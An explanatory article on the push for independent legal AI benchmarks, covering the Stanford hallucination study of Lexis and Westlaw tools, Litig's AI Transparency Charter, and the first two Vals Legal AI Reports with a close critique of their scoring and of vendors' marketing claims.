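# Richard Tromans's case for independent legal AI benchmarks, and the Vals Legal AI Reports

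## Why did Richard Tromans call for shared tests of legal AI, and what came of it?

Richard Tromans is a London consultant and journalist who founded Artificial Lawyer, a legal technology news site, in 2016. Before that, he was head of research at the consulting firm Jomati and held editorial jobs at *Legal Week* and *The European Lawyer* (Ambrogi, 2016, *Another new legal technology blog*). The menu on Artificial Lawyer's *GenAI Accuracy* page lists the site's Legal Innovators conferences and several years of product walk-through videos.

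Since June 2024 Tromans has argued that the legal sector needs shared, public measures of how accurate its generative AI is. Generative AI (genAI) is software built on a large language model that produces text in answer to a request. A lawyer can use a general model such as ChatGPT, or a legal AI product, which combines a language model with legal sources, search and workflow features. Either can hallucinate, or state something false or invented as fact. In one well-known case a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. Tromans says that in mid-2024 lawyers and vendors (the companies that sell legal AI products) had no shared benchmark.

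### The Stanford study

The argument for shared tests began with a dispute over how often legal AI tools hallucinate. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States, and both had started selling genAI research tools with bold promises. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that the company's method cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". That method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a legal database for relevant documents, then passes them to the language model along with the question, so that the model can base its answer on them rather than on what it learned in training.

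In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested those promises. The team, mostly at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running them, to avoid being accused of picking ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam practice papers. Seventy depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels.

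The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave correct statements without citations, and as accurate only if it was both correct and properly sourced. This test is much stricter than checking whether the cited case exists. When they asked LexisNexis's tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case that another judge had decided. The link worked, so the answer met the advertised promise in the narrowest sense, but it was still wrong.

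| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19–20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4, a general model that the researchers ran without any legal database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, a figure that LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) repeats. So the legal products beat the general model, but by much less than their advertising suggested. The scoring rule also put Westlaw's tool at some disadvantage. One false statement counted against the whole answer, so longer answers were more likely to fail, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

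The first version of the study, in May 2024, had a real weakness because the only Thomson Reuters tool it tested was Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on practice guides by in-house lawyers and not on case law. Tromans's site, Artificial Lawyer, was among the critics. Its article *Problematic Stanford GenAI Study Takes Aim at Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis* (2024) objected that the researchers had used the wrong data to get case law results. The researchers had asked Thomson Reuters three times for access to its Westlaw tool, which critics wanted them to test, and the company had refused. After publication it granted access, and the researchers ran the same questions on the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

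Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that internal tests showed the tool was about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers had graded the answer to each of several hundred real research questions, and a senior lawyer had settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study had included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

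That explanation does not fit the results very well. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, reported the highest accuracy on the false-premise questions, which are the odd ones, and lower accuracy on the kinds that lawyers ask in practice. Strictness about incomplete answers cannot explain the whole gap either. Full marks for every incomplete answer would raise Westlaw's score to 67%, still far short of 90%. That leaves some difference in the choice of questions or in what counts as an error, but Dahn's reply included neither the questions nor the marking rule. He did say that Thomson Reuters wanted outside evaluation, and he proposed a consortium to build benchmarks. Artificial Lawyer, reporting on the reply in *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), took the view that objective benchmarks agreed by the legal community "would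 go a long way to helping", especially before firms bought the software.

All of these figures describe products as they stood in spring 2024, so they shouldn't be quoted as current error rates. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for that reason. It also notes that in April 2026 a US federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool.

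### Tromans's argument

Tromans published his own case on 17 June 2024, in Artificial Lawyer's *We Need To Talk About GenAI Accuracy*. He argued first that firms buy genAI to save time, but wrong answers waste it, so a tool that errs often enough makes lawyers slower.

Tromans rejected the argument, made by some commentators after the Stanford study, that lawyers should treat genAI like a paralegal, expecting mistakes and checking everything. He called this "not just reckless, it's unworkable", because of how work moves up through a firm. A senior lawyer rewrites a junior's draft and adds points the junior missed, but takes the base facts on trust. Tromans compared this with a newspaper, where an editor may rework a young reporter's entire article but will not repeat the interview. If the editor had to, there would be no point in employing the reporter. When an AI tool gets base facts wrong,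 the errors are therefore in the part of the work that senior lawyers don't expect to redo.

The comparison slightly overstates his case, because looking up a citation takes a minute or two, while repeating an interview may take a day, and a careful firm checks citations before it files anything. His point is stronger for the other errors the Stanford team counted besides invented cases, in which the cited case is real but does not support the claim. To catch one of those, a lawyer has to read the case and work out whether it is still good law, which is most of the job the tool was supposed to do.

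He then asked what the tests should measure, and thought there could be no single answer. A case citation is either right or wrong, and only 100% accuracy is acceptable. An introductory commentary is mostly a matter of style. A summary of a 100-page document can be free of errors and still omit something important, and lawyers will disagree about what was important. When a tool redrafts a clause from a firm's playbook (its list of preferred wordings), a reviewer can check whether it picked the right wording, but whether the clause is good is partly a matter of taste.

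A single figure can mislead even for plain searching. The older generation of contract review tools had two standard measures: recall, the share of relevant items that the tool finds, and precision, the share of items it returns that are relevant. If a contract contains 10 relevant clauses and a tool returns 15 passages, 9 of them relevant, its recall is 90% (9 of 10) but its precision is 60% (9 of 15). Tromans quoted Tim Pullan, chief executive of the contract review company ThoughtRiver, who warned that vendors claiming 90% could have precision about that low. Pullan added that hallucination is a precision problem. Inventing a case doesn't lower recall, so a vendor that reports only recall can leave its inventions out of the score.

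Tromans expected getting vendors to take part to be the harder obstacle. In 2016 he had asked several AI companies to do a "bake-off", a joint comparison on the same work, and none of the major ones agreed. He attributed their refusal to fear that a rival would look more accurate, though he quoted none of them. He hoped that if Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis set a standard, other vendors would look bad for staying away.

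The best objection to all this appeared about a week later on his own site, Artificial Lawyer. In *GenAI Hallucinations?*, an anonymous writer who works in legal technology asked what the tools' error rates should be compared with. Lawyers make mistakes too, which is why regulators in England and Wales require firms to carry professional indemnity insurance. The writer put its cost at about 1.5% of turnover for larger firms, but noted that this doesn't show legal work is 98.5% accurate. Supervisors, opposing lawyers and clients catch many errors before they turn into claims, and others go unnoticed. The writer saw no basis for dismissing the tools until someone knew how often lawyers are wrong and how much error clients will tolerate.

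In a reply printed underneath, the site conceded that if people are to judge AI, "it seems fair to judge human accuracy too", and that there are no public data on how accurate lawyers are once they have qualified. But it maintained that, whoever makes the errors, there is some error rate at which senior lawyers can no longer check the work and the firm stops functioning. The two positions are compatible, and the anonymous writer had shown that an AI benchmark means little without a human score beside it, which is an argument for more measurement. Two weeks after his first article, Tromans called the comparison with human lawyers a valid question, but one that leads "down a rabbit hole", because lawyers differ so much from each other and from task to task.

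### The proposal

That remark comes from *Why We Need Standards For Legal GenAI*, which Tromans published in Artificial Lawyer on 1 July 2024. He argued that law firms were buying genAI as if they were buying a car with no standards for safety, speed or fuel consumption, from a salesperson who was vague even about the price. Each firm had to run its own trials with improvised measures and bear all the cost and risk. With shared benchmarks, he argued, a vendor could state its accuracy for a given use on common measures and publish how it had tested. Buyers could skip some of their trials, and vendors would close sales faster or move on sooner.

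Tromans described four levels that such an effort might reach:

1. Firms and vendors talk, share information about their tests and perhaps promise more openness. There is no formal outcome.
2. The parties formally agree on a set of benchmarks and the standards behind them, and vendors commit to transparency. No body stands behind the agreement, so it lasts as long as individuals keep it going.
3. An existing or new organisation takes over the benchmarks as part of its formal role. It might test products itself and publish the results.
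4. Something close to a regulator enforces the rules, with penalties that might be no more than taking away a quality badge. He thought this the least likely.

Meanwhile, vendors evaluated their products separately. Screens, a contract review company, announced 97.5% accuracy in June 2024; Paxton AI reported just under 94% on a Stanford test in July; and Harvey, one of the best-known legal AI start-ups, launched its own evaluation method in September. In October, Thomson Reuters' *Legal AI Benchmarking* (2024) described how the company tests CoCounsel. Vendors were more open than Tromans had found them in 2016, but buyers could not directly compare any two of these evaluations.

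### From a benchmark to a Charter

The article also announced a project to do better, hosted by the Legal IT Innovators Group (Litig). Joanna Goodman described Litig in the *Law Gazette* in 2024 as a membership organisation of around 90 IT leaders in UK law firms. John Craske, head of innovation at the law firm CMS and a Litig board member, led the project, with support from Tromans's site and another trade publication, Legal IT Insider.

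About 40 people from law firms, companies' legal departments and vendors met at CMS's London office on 1 August 2024, where Tromans gave the opening talk. By then Craske had recast the four levels, ranking them by how much of the test people had agreed on rather than, as Tromans had, by how strong an institution stood behind the outcome. Litig's *AI Benchmarking Initiative* (2024) explains Craske's version. At the first level, vendors that quote accuracy figures disclose their method and data, so that anyone with access to the tool can repeat the test. At the second, everyone tests by an agreed method. The third adds agreed use cases, with sample questions and criteria for a valid answer. The fourth is a "kitemark" (a British term for a quality mark) from an independent organisation.

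Most of those present wanted step two or three, according to Artificial Lawyer's *GenAI Benchmarks Initiative*. A kitemark looked too slow and too expensive. Some thought vendors should do the testing, but there was also a view that start-ups could not afford it. Artificial Lawyer replied that small companies such as Screens and Paxton had published results, while the larger ones had avoided it. Someone suggested a free public directory ranking every tool by use case, though nobody knew who would run it.

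By December Tromans had changed his mind about what the project should aim for. In Artificial Lawyer's *Benchmarking Update + The Need For A GenAI Compass* (2024) he argued that a fixed accuracy figure is "at best an approximation", because users phrase their requests differently, vendors rework their products, and the underlying models improve from month to month. He proposed a "GenAI Compass" instead, which meant defining a handful of core uses, saying what a good output looks like in each, giving a broad expectation of accuracy, and looking for steady improvement.

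This was a considerable retreat from July, when the whole attraction had been that vendors could state their scores and buyers could compare them. Scores do go out of date, as the Stanford figures quickly did, but that is a reason to repeat the test every few months. A buyer choosing between two products this quarter gets little help from knowing that both are improving.

Litig also started with common definitions and transparency, because of what its website calls "the challenges of agreeing metric-based benchmarks". It launched an AI Transparency Charter on 22 October 2025. Signatories promise to be open about how their products use AI, to back performance claims with test data and methods, to address bias, and to say where a tool works well and where lawyers should not rely on it. They also commit to tracking environmental impact and following regulation such as the EU AI Act. Vendors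 can use the Charter's accompanying template, the Transparency Statement, to set out a product's underlying models, testing and limits.

Nobody has to publish that statement. Craske told Legal IT Insider, in *Litig unveils AI Transparency Charter to promote responsible AI adoption*, that the Charter itself requires no confidential information and that the statement is "where the rubber hits the road". He hoped vendors would eventually publish theirs, or at least show them to prospective customers.

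Those who sign receive a kitemark badge. Craske told Tromans's site that Litig does not "have the resource to monitor or audit compliance", though it will respond if someone reports a breach (Artificial Lawyer, *Litig Calls on Industry to Sign Legal AI Charter*). The badge therefore shows only that a company has signed. Litig does not test the products, so a vendor with a poor tool could display the badge honestly as long as it was open about how poor the tool was. The site still welcomed the Charter, and pointed out that it had itself backed the compass approach over specific benchmarks.

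Few companies have signed the Charter. Litig says that more than 300 professionals contributed to it, and Craske said at the launch that it needed a critical mass. As of May 2026, Litig's *Registered Organisations* page listed four signatories: TrialView, unwildered, Harvey and Jylo. LegalTechTalk's *Verifi joins Litig AI Transparency Charter* reports a fifth, Verifi. Harvey's signing is notable because Tromans had teased the company in June 2024 for hardly ever speaking to the press. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, whose tools started the argument, are not on the list. Neither is iManage, a vendor that served on the committee behind the Charter and praised it in the launch announcement (British Legal IT Forum, 2025).

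This is step one on Craske's scale, and perhaps only part of it, since step one was meant to let anyone with access to a tool repeat the vendor's test. It is level one on Tromans's scale, with the addition of a signed document, because level two requires agreed benchmarks and the Charter contains none. The badge nevertheless takes its name from the top of both scales. Litig looked to Vals AI, an American evaluation company, for actual test results. In its October 2025 summary, Litig promised to keep its work aligned with that of Vals AI, which had published scores that February for several legal AI products and for lawyers doing the same tasks.

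## What did the first Vals report test, and what did it find?

Vals AI, a San Francisco company that Rayan Krishnan co-founded in August 2023, published the first Vals Legal AI Report (VLAIR) on 27 February 2025. The study compared four legal AI products with a group of lawyers on seven kinds of task. Legaltech Hub, a firm that analyses the legal technology market, helped to design the study and recruit the participants. Legaltech Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms* says that planning began before the Stanford study came out. Nikki Shaver, the firm's chief executive, thought that the Stanford results had damaged trust in the market and made vendors more eager to take part.

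### How the test worked

The questions came from eight law firms, called the Consortium Firms. Reed Smith, Fisher Phillips, McDermott Will & Emery and Ogletree Deakins agreed to be named, and the other four stayed anonymous. The firms told Vals which kinds of work they wanted tested, then supplied questions, documents, a model answer to each question and a list of the points a correct answer had to contain. They wrote more than 500 of these sets. The seven tasks in the February report used 240 questions, and Vals kept legal research for a separate study.

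Vendors chose which tasks to enter. They could also withdraw after seeing their results, but Vals would disclose the withdrawal, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores in first major industry GenAI benchmarking*. LexisNexis withdrew from this report entirely.

Cognia Law, a company that supplies lawyers for outsourced work, recruited "average" independent lawyers to do the same tasks without generative AI. The lawyers received the same instructions and documents as the products, including some documents that ran to 900 pages, and had two weeks to answer. They thought they were doing ordinary client work. Vals called their score the Lawyer Baseline.

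Vals had a language model mark the answers without telling it who had written them. For each check, Vals gave it the firm's model answer, one required point and some guidance, and it returned a pass or a fail with an explanation. In most tasks, the score is the share of checks passed. For data extraction, Vals averaged the scores of the 30 questions, so a question with 40 items to find counted the same as a question with one. The original plan, described in LegalTechTalk's *Vals AI, the LLM evaluator, Announces a Market-First Legal AI Benchmarking Study*, was to consider usefulness, style and format as well, but the published scores concentrate on accuracy.

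### The scores

The four products were Harvey Assistant, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, Vincent AI from the legal database company vLex, and Oliver from the start-up Vecflow. The scores below come from Vals AI's *Industry Reports* and describe the products as they stood by early 2025. Vecflow said at publication that the tests were already six months old.

| Task | What it involved | Products tested | Lawyer Baseline | Best AI score |
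|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | Copying specified clauses or facts out of documents | 4 | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey) |
| Document Q&A | Answering a question about one document | 4 | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey) |
| Document summarisation | Summarising all or part of a document | 4 | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Redlining | Amending contract wording, or explaining marked changes | 2 | 79.7% | 65.0% (Harvey) |
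| Transcript analysis | Answering questions about a court transcript | 2 | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey) |
| Chronology generation | Listing the events in a document by date | 3 | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey) |
| EDGAR research | Finding facts in US public company filings | 1 | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

The best product beat the lawyers on four tasks, tied on one and lost on two. The best product was one of four entrants in each of the first three rows, but the only entrant in the last. Harvey withdrew from EDGAR research, and vLex withdrew from chronologies. The products were also between six and 80 times faster than the lawyers.

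Vals gave two figures for Harvey's redlining score, 65.0% in its table and 59.4% in its text, both below the lawyers' score. The lower figure equals 41 of the task's 69 checks, but no whole number of checks gives 65.0%.

Some of the four wins are more solid than others. Vals printed a margin beside every score, such as 70.1% ± 5.2 for the lawyers in document Q&A, using formulas from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). For a score *p* based on *n* independent checks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.701 and *n* = 77, this is 5.2 points, so the printed margin is one standard error. A 95% confidence interval, the range usually quoted, is 1.96 times as wide, or about 10 points either way.

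The simplest way to calculate the margin of error for the difference between two scores is to square their standard errors, add them, take the square root and multiply by 1.96. Harvey's 24.7-point lead over the lawyers in document Q&A has a margin of about 11 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its 4-point lead in data extraction has a margin of about 9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. That leaves three tasks on which the best product clearly outscored the lawyers.

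Even these margins are probably too narrow, since the formula treats every check as independent. The 54 transcript checks came from 30 questions about six documents. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping can understate a standard error by a factor of three. Comparing respondents question by question would make the estimates somewhat more precise, but Vals reported only the overall scores.

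### What earned the marks

The lawyers lost many marks by being brief. When asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach, they correctly answered that it could, but left out the time the other side sometimes had to fix the problem. All the AI products mentioned it. Vals AI noticed that longer answers tended to score higher on some tasks, and suggested that the lawyers wrote short answers because nobody had told them who the answers were for or why they were needed.

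The marking rule made this worse. Each check tested whether a required point was in the answer, so a tool lost marks for leaving something out but not necessarily for adding something irrelevant or false. The Stanford team had done nearly the reverse, failing a whole answer for one false statement. In Tim Pullan's terms, the Vals scores are closer to recall than to precision, so they reveal little about hallucination, the problem that started the argument over benchmarks. When asked what had changed in a licence agreement, Harvey listed the one real change along with many that nobody had made. Vincent AI lost marks for declining to answer when it lacked the data, which Vals itself thought was better behaviour than inventing something.

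Some of the lawyers' errors were of substance rather than style. One question asked how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the former head of the blood-testing company Theranos, at a deposition. Page 2 of the transcript lists three, but page 14 shows that two others, who appeared for Theranos, also represented Holmes in her role as its chief executive. The firms' answer was five, and only Vincent AI gave that answer.

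The products had other disadvantages in the two tasks that the lawyers won, redlining and research in EDGAR, the US securities regulator's filing database. Vals tested redlining with Harvey's and vLex's general assistants because their dedicated redlining features didn't suit the questions. For the EDGAR research, the lawyers could use Google and the regulator's search page, while it was unclear whether the products could reach every type of filing. The results are therefore weak evidence that lawyers were better at either task.

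It is also unclear how well the AI judge marked. Vals acknowledged that the judge could not replace an expert human grader. It described a second review of failed checks but not of passed ones, and such a review can only raise scores. It also did not publish how often the judge agreed with lawyers. Vals researchers did publish this for a later benchmark of legal research. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three attorneys and three candidate AI judges mark the same 341 items. The judge they chose agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict 87.4% of the time, while agreement among the attorneys was 83.4%.

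The same benchmark uses all-pass grading, which counts an answer only if it meets every criterion. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, earned 85.4% of the available marks but got only 42.9% of the answers completely right. The 2025 scores came from different tasks, so this gap can't be applied to them. Still, CoCounsel's 77.2% for summaries does not mean that 77.2% of its summaries were complete.

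Checklists may also be a poor way to rank legal writing. For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to judge them. The lawyers' rankings had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order when they compared answers side by side, but only 0.150 when they scored them against checklists (1 would be a perfect match). The researchers used different checklists from Vals's and created the differences in quality by varying the instructions to a single model, so the finding may not fully apply to Vals's results. It is still a reason for caution about CoCounsel's five-point lead over Harvey in summarising, which was within the margin of error anyway.

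The legal services company Elevate made a broader complaint that August in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2025). It argued that the fewer details evaluators provide, the more readers have to trust that their own assumptions match the evaluators'. For example, Vals did not name the model that did the marking or say how many lawyers Cognia had supplied.

### Checking a marketing claim

Vendors soon cited the scores. Thomson Reuters says in *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* that CoCounsel scored between 73.2% and 89.6% on four tasks, "each exceeding the Lawyer Baseline by more than 10 points". The task scores in Vals AI's *CoCounsel* (2025) contradict this.

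| Task | CoCounsel | Lawyer Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document Q&A | 89.6% | 70.1% | +19.5 |
| Document summarisation | 77.2% | 50.3% | +26.9 |
| Data extraction | 73.2% | 71.1% | +2.1 |
| Chronology generation | 78.0% | 80.2% | −2.2 |
| Average | 79.5% | 67.9% | +11.6 |

CoCounsel beat the lawyers by more than 10 points on average across four tasks, and by that much on two of them individually. It was barely ahead on data extraction and behind on chronologies. The mistaken claim that it won by that margin on every task may have started with Vals, which wrote that CoCounsel had surpassed the lawyers "in those four tasks alone by more than 10 points", which could easily be read as referring to each task. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* also reported that CoCounsel beat the lawyers on all four.

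Thomson Reuters also says, correctly, that CoCounsel's average was the highest of any vendor, but Vals warned against comparing averages because the vendors entered different tasks. On CoCounsel's four tasks, Harvey averaged about 80.6%.

vLex was generous to itself too. It said that Vincent AI had met or surpassed the lawyers on four tasks out of five, as reported in Legal IT Insider's *vLex and Vecflow give their key takeaways on Vals AI GenAI benchmarking*. Vals AI's *Vincent AI* (2025) puts it above them on three. The fourth must be data extraction, where it scored 69.2% to their 71.1%. That is close enough to call a draw statistically, but by the same standard its 2.6-point win in document Q&A was a draw as well.

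### The response in Artificial Lawyer

Tromans's site, Artificial Lawyer, asked Vals about the risk of an "empirical fallacy", in which researchers find the result they are looking for. In *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, Krishnan replied that the questions came from law firms and reflected work the firms needed done, so the questions did not particularly favour the vendors. Tara Waters, who led the project, added that the firms had not designed the questions for AI tools.

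This is a good answer to the suspicion that someone picked easy questions, but the marking rule still favoured long answers, whoever wrote the questions. Client confidentiality also limited the firms' choices, because they couldn't hand over past work. Vals dropped a planned task on e-discovery (searching electronic records for evidence) for lack of data. Each chronology drew on a single document, whereas in a real dispute a lawyer may have to piece one together from a large and varied collection.

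The "AL View" in Artificial Lawyer's *vLex + Vecflow Comment on Vals AI Study Results* (2025) was that legal AI as a whole had come out the winner, and that the tools could be of real benefit without being perfect. Vals AI (2025) was more cautious in its press release, saying that AI was outperforming lawyers "but only in the easy cases". That description doesn't fit transcript analysis very well, since the products had to read badly formatted scans, often more than 900 pages long, and the lawyers scored only 53.7%.

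The same Artificial Lawyer article included comments from two vendors. Ed Walters, vLex's chief strategy officer, was pleased with Vincent AI's scores, given that the tasks didn't use vLex's large legal database. Vecflow said that Oliver's research capabilities "stand unmatched in the legal tech sector". Oliver was the only product remaining in the EDGAR research task, and it scored 15 points below the lawyers.

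The most detailed criticism on the site came from Noah Waisberg, a former mergers lawyer who runs the contract analysis company Zuva. Waisberg (2025), in *‘Missed-MFN-Gate’ and AI Contract Review*, picked out one data extraction question, which asked for any text relating to a most favoured nation (MFN) clause. Such a clause promises a customer terms at least as good as anyone else's. A company that buys a business can become bound by one, so lawyers checking the contracts before a deal need to find it. In this contract, a supplier promised access to its staff "no less favorable than what it provides any other customer", without using the term MFN. CoCounsel and the lawyers found the sentence. Harvey returned irrelevant text, and Vincent AI and Oliver found nothing.

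Waisberg ran Zuva's tool on the full 79-page contract and on shortened versions, in PDF and Word, and it found the clause every time. He had no access to the products Vals had tested, so he tried GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, as a rough stand-in. It couldn't process the files he uploaded. When he gave it a link to the contract, and later the pasted text, its answers stated that there was no MFN clause. Later that day, the same prompts produced an answer that quoted the right sentence, along with much other text, but still stated that the contract had no explicit MFN clause.

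Waisberg sells a competing product and knew the answer before he ran his test. He admitted that one sentence in one contract can't establish an error rate, and Vals had warned readers not to treat its examples as overall findings. He had also heard that the vendors ran their own tools in the study, but Vals reported that it collected the answers itself, automatically where it could.

His example does show a limitation of the average scores. Vals gave every data extraction question equal weight, so missing an MFN clause lowered a product's score no more than missing a routine one. Harvey came first in that task, two points ahead of CoCounsel, but a firm checking contracts for an acquisition might well have preferred CoCounsel, which found the clause. To choose properly, the firm would need scores for each type of clause across many contracts. Vals used 29 documents, whereas Waisberg said that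 Zuva usually tests on hundreds.

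## Did the second Vals report show that AI is better than lawyers at legal research?

In mid-October 2025 Vals AI published its second report, on legal research. All four AI products it tested outscored a group of lawyers. The results support the claim that the products gave better first answers to fairly simple questions than lawyers from one firm, who spent about 23 minutes on each question. That is narrower than the claim that AI is "better than humans", which soon spread in posts on LinkedIn.

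### The questions and the marking

Vals studied legal research separately because lawyers' use of AI for it was under growing scrutiny. By then there were more than 370 reported cases worldwide of AI-assisted court submissions with hallucinated citations or faulty legal analysis, according to Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025).

The Consortium Firms, which now included Paul Hastings and Paul Weiss, supplied 200 questions on US law, each with a model answer and the sources they expected. *Readme* (Hurlburt, 2025), an article for the law firm Dentons Canada, lists the ten types of question, which include confirming a definition, summarising a court's holding, applying the law to a set of facts and surveying the law of all 50 states. Each question came with a hint such as "Search California primary law", so the products did not have to determine where to search. Vals later dropped one question because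 its hint named the wrong jurisdiction, a mistake that the lawyers and three of the four products had identified.

Three of the products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, were legal AI tools from smaller vendors. The fourth was ChatGPT, which Vals included because a general model was the most common request from readers of the first report. The biggest legal research vendors were absent. Vals collected the answers in the first three weeks of July 2025, asking each product every question at least three times. It allowed no follow-up questions and used none of the products' specialised workflows. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* expected vendors to object that three months was a long delay in such a fast-moving field.

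For the Lawyer Baseline, a US law firm supplied lawyers who had experience doing research for clients. They answered the same questions within two weeks, using any tools they liked except generative AI.

This time lawyers and law librarians, rather than a language model, marked the answers, and they weren't told who had written them. At least two people marked each answer, Vals averaged their scores, and a third person checked any zeros. Hurlburt notes that the AI answers were two to three times as long as the lawyers', so the markers could probably still tell some of them apart.

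The evaluators gave marks for three things:

| Criterion | Weight | Full marks | One mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0–3) | 50% | Correct, with at most minor omissions | Right conclusion, but with errors or gaps that cast doubt on the whole answer |
| Authoritativeness (0–3) | 40% | Cites the sources in the model answer | Cites some of them, but also sources that don't support the answer, or leaves claims without a citation |
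| Appropriateness (0–2) | 10% | Ready to send to a client or colleague | Too long, too short, or in need of at least 15 minutes' correction |

An answer that earns 3 out of 3 for accuracy, 1 out of 3 for authoritativeness and 2 out of 2 for appropriateness would score 50 + 13.3 + 10 = 73.3%, above the lawyers' average of 69%. But the single mark for authoritativeness may mean that the answer cites a case that doesn't support it, which the Stanford team would have counted as a hallucination. A correct, well-written answer with no sources would still get 60%. A firm therefore can't work out from the averages how often a product will give it a bad citation.

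The marking was still better than in February, when the checks only tested whether an answer contained the required points. In October the evaluators could also take marks off for false statements.

### The results

Counsel Stack scored 78% overall, Alexi 77%, Midpage 76%, ChatGPT 74% and the lawyers 69%, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. The scores for each criterion in the table below come from Scott's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025).

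| | Legal AI products (average) | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 71% |
| Authoritativeness | 76% | 70% | 68% |
| Appropriateness | 70% | 67% | 60% |
| Overall | 77% | 74% | 69% |

ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products overall, and more accurate on five of the ten question types. It scored 6 points lower on sources, which lowered its overall score by 2.4 points after weighting and accounts for most of the legal products' overall lead. ChatGPT had better sources only on the question type that required the latest guidance. It searches the open web by default, while legal products often search only their own databases. Vals AI concluded that access to a proprietary database makes a difference, but thought the gap might close as more products adopted Deep Research, a feature that searches at length before answering.

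The legal products also had technical faults. Counsel Stack returned nothing for four questions and Midpage nothing for three.

Fourteen questions covered the law of more than one jurisdiction, and scores on these were 14 points lower on average. Only ChatGPT did as well on them as on the rest. Fourteen questions are too few to establish much, but Legal Research Bench, a larger benchmark Vals released in 2026, had a similar result. It included 116 questions that required a model to combine several authorities or reconcile conflicting ones. The 13 models Drozdov and colleagues tested got 20.4% of these completely right, against 29.9% of the others.

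The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten question types. Vals attributed this to the lawyers' judgement and understanding of context. One of the four wins, on 50-state surveys, is very weak evidence. Hurlburt reports that the lawyers were well ahead, but there was only one such question, and Counsel Stack timed out on it.

A better example of the lawyers' advantage is a question about California law. It asked whether a buyer could undo a deal or claim triple damages "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers understood that "sponsor" meant a financial sponsor and that the deal was a sale of securities. They cited the right part of the California Corporations Code and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because they took the question to be about real estate, missed the right provisions, or both. (The firm's own model answer mentioned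 damages but not triple damages, so the evaluators could not simply mark against it.)

The lawyers scored 18% on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits and trade associations, while the AI products all scored between 80% and 100%. The commission generally does not have jurisdiction, but there are exceptions, such as when an association brings significant economic benefits to its members. All the AI products explained the exceptions and the cases behind them. The lawyers gave the definition in the statute and cited one weak case, with little explanation of why it was relevant. The difference mattered because a client who runs a trade association would need to know about the exceptions.

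### A margin that does not add up

Vals reported that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, or 75%, and that where they won, they won by 31 percentage points on average. Where the lawyers won, their average margin was 9 points. If all these figures are on the same scale and the lawyers won the remaining quarter, the overall gap should be:

0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21 points

Any ties would make it slightly larger. But the products' actual leads over the lawyers were between 5 and 9 points.

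The overall scores are probably reliable, because they agree with the scores for each criterion. The lawyers' criterion scores of 71, 68 and 60, weighted at 50%, 40% and 10%, average 68.7, which rounds to the reported 69%. The problem is more likely in how Vals defined a win.

Vals may have compared the lawyers with the best of the four AI answers to each question. This is plausible, and would mean that the best answers averaged about 90%, while the average product scored 76%. But the 31-point margin would then be much less useful to a buyer, because a lawyer normally has one research tool and can't know in advance which of the four would answer a given question best.

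Vals may also have calculated the margins only from questions on which all four products beat the lawyers, or all four lost. The 31-point margin would then apply to fewer than 150 questions.

Scott took the 9-point margin to apply to the four question types on which the lawyers led, rather than to individual questions. This is unlikely to be the explanation. If the AI products won 150 questions by 31 points, the lawyers would have had to win the other 50 by about 64 points each to bring the overall gap down to 7. Until Vals explains the calculation, the 5-to-9-point range is safer to quote.

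The differences between the products are less certain. Miller gives an example of a test with 198 questions, each marked right or wrong. It would reliably detect only gaps of at least 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. Partial credit makes scores less noisy, so the Vals test could probably detect smaller gaps. If the gap between two products varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 33 points, as in another of Miller's examples, the 95% margin of error on the average gap is about 4.6 points with 200 questions.

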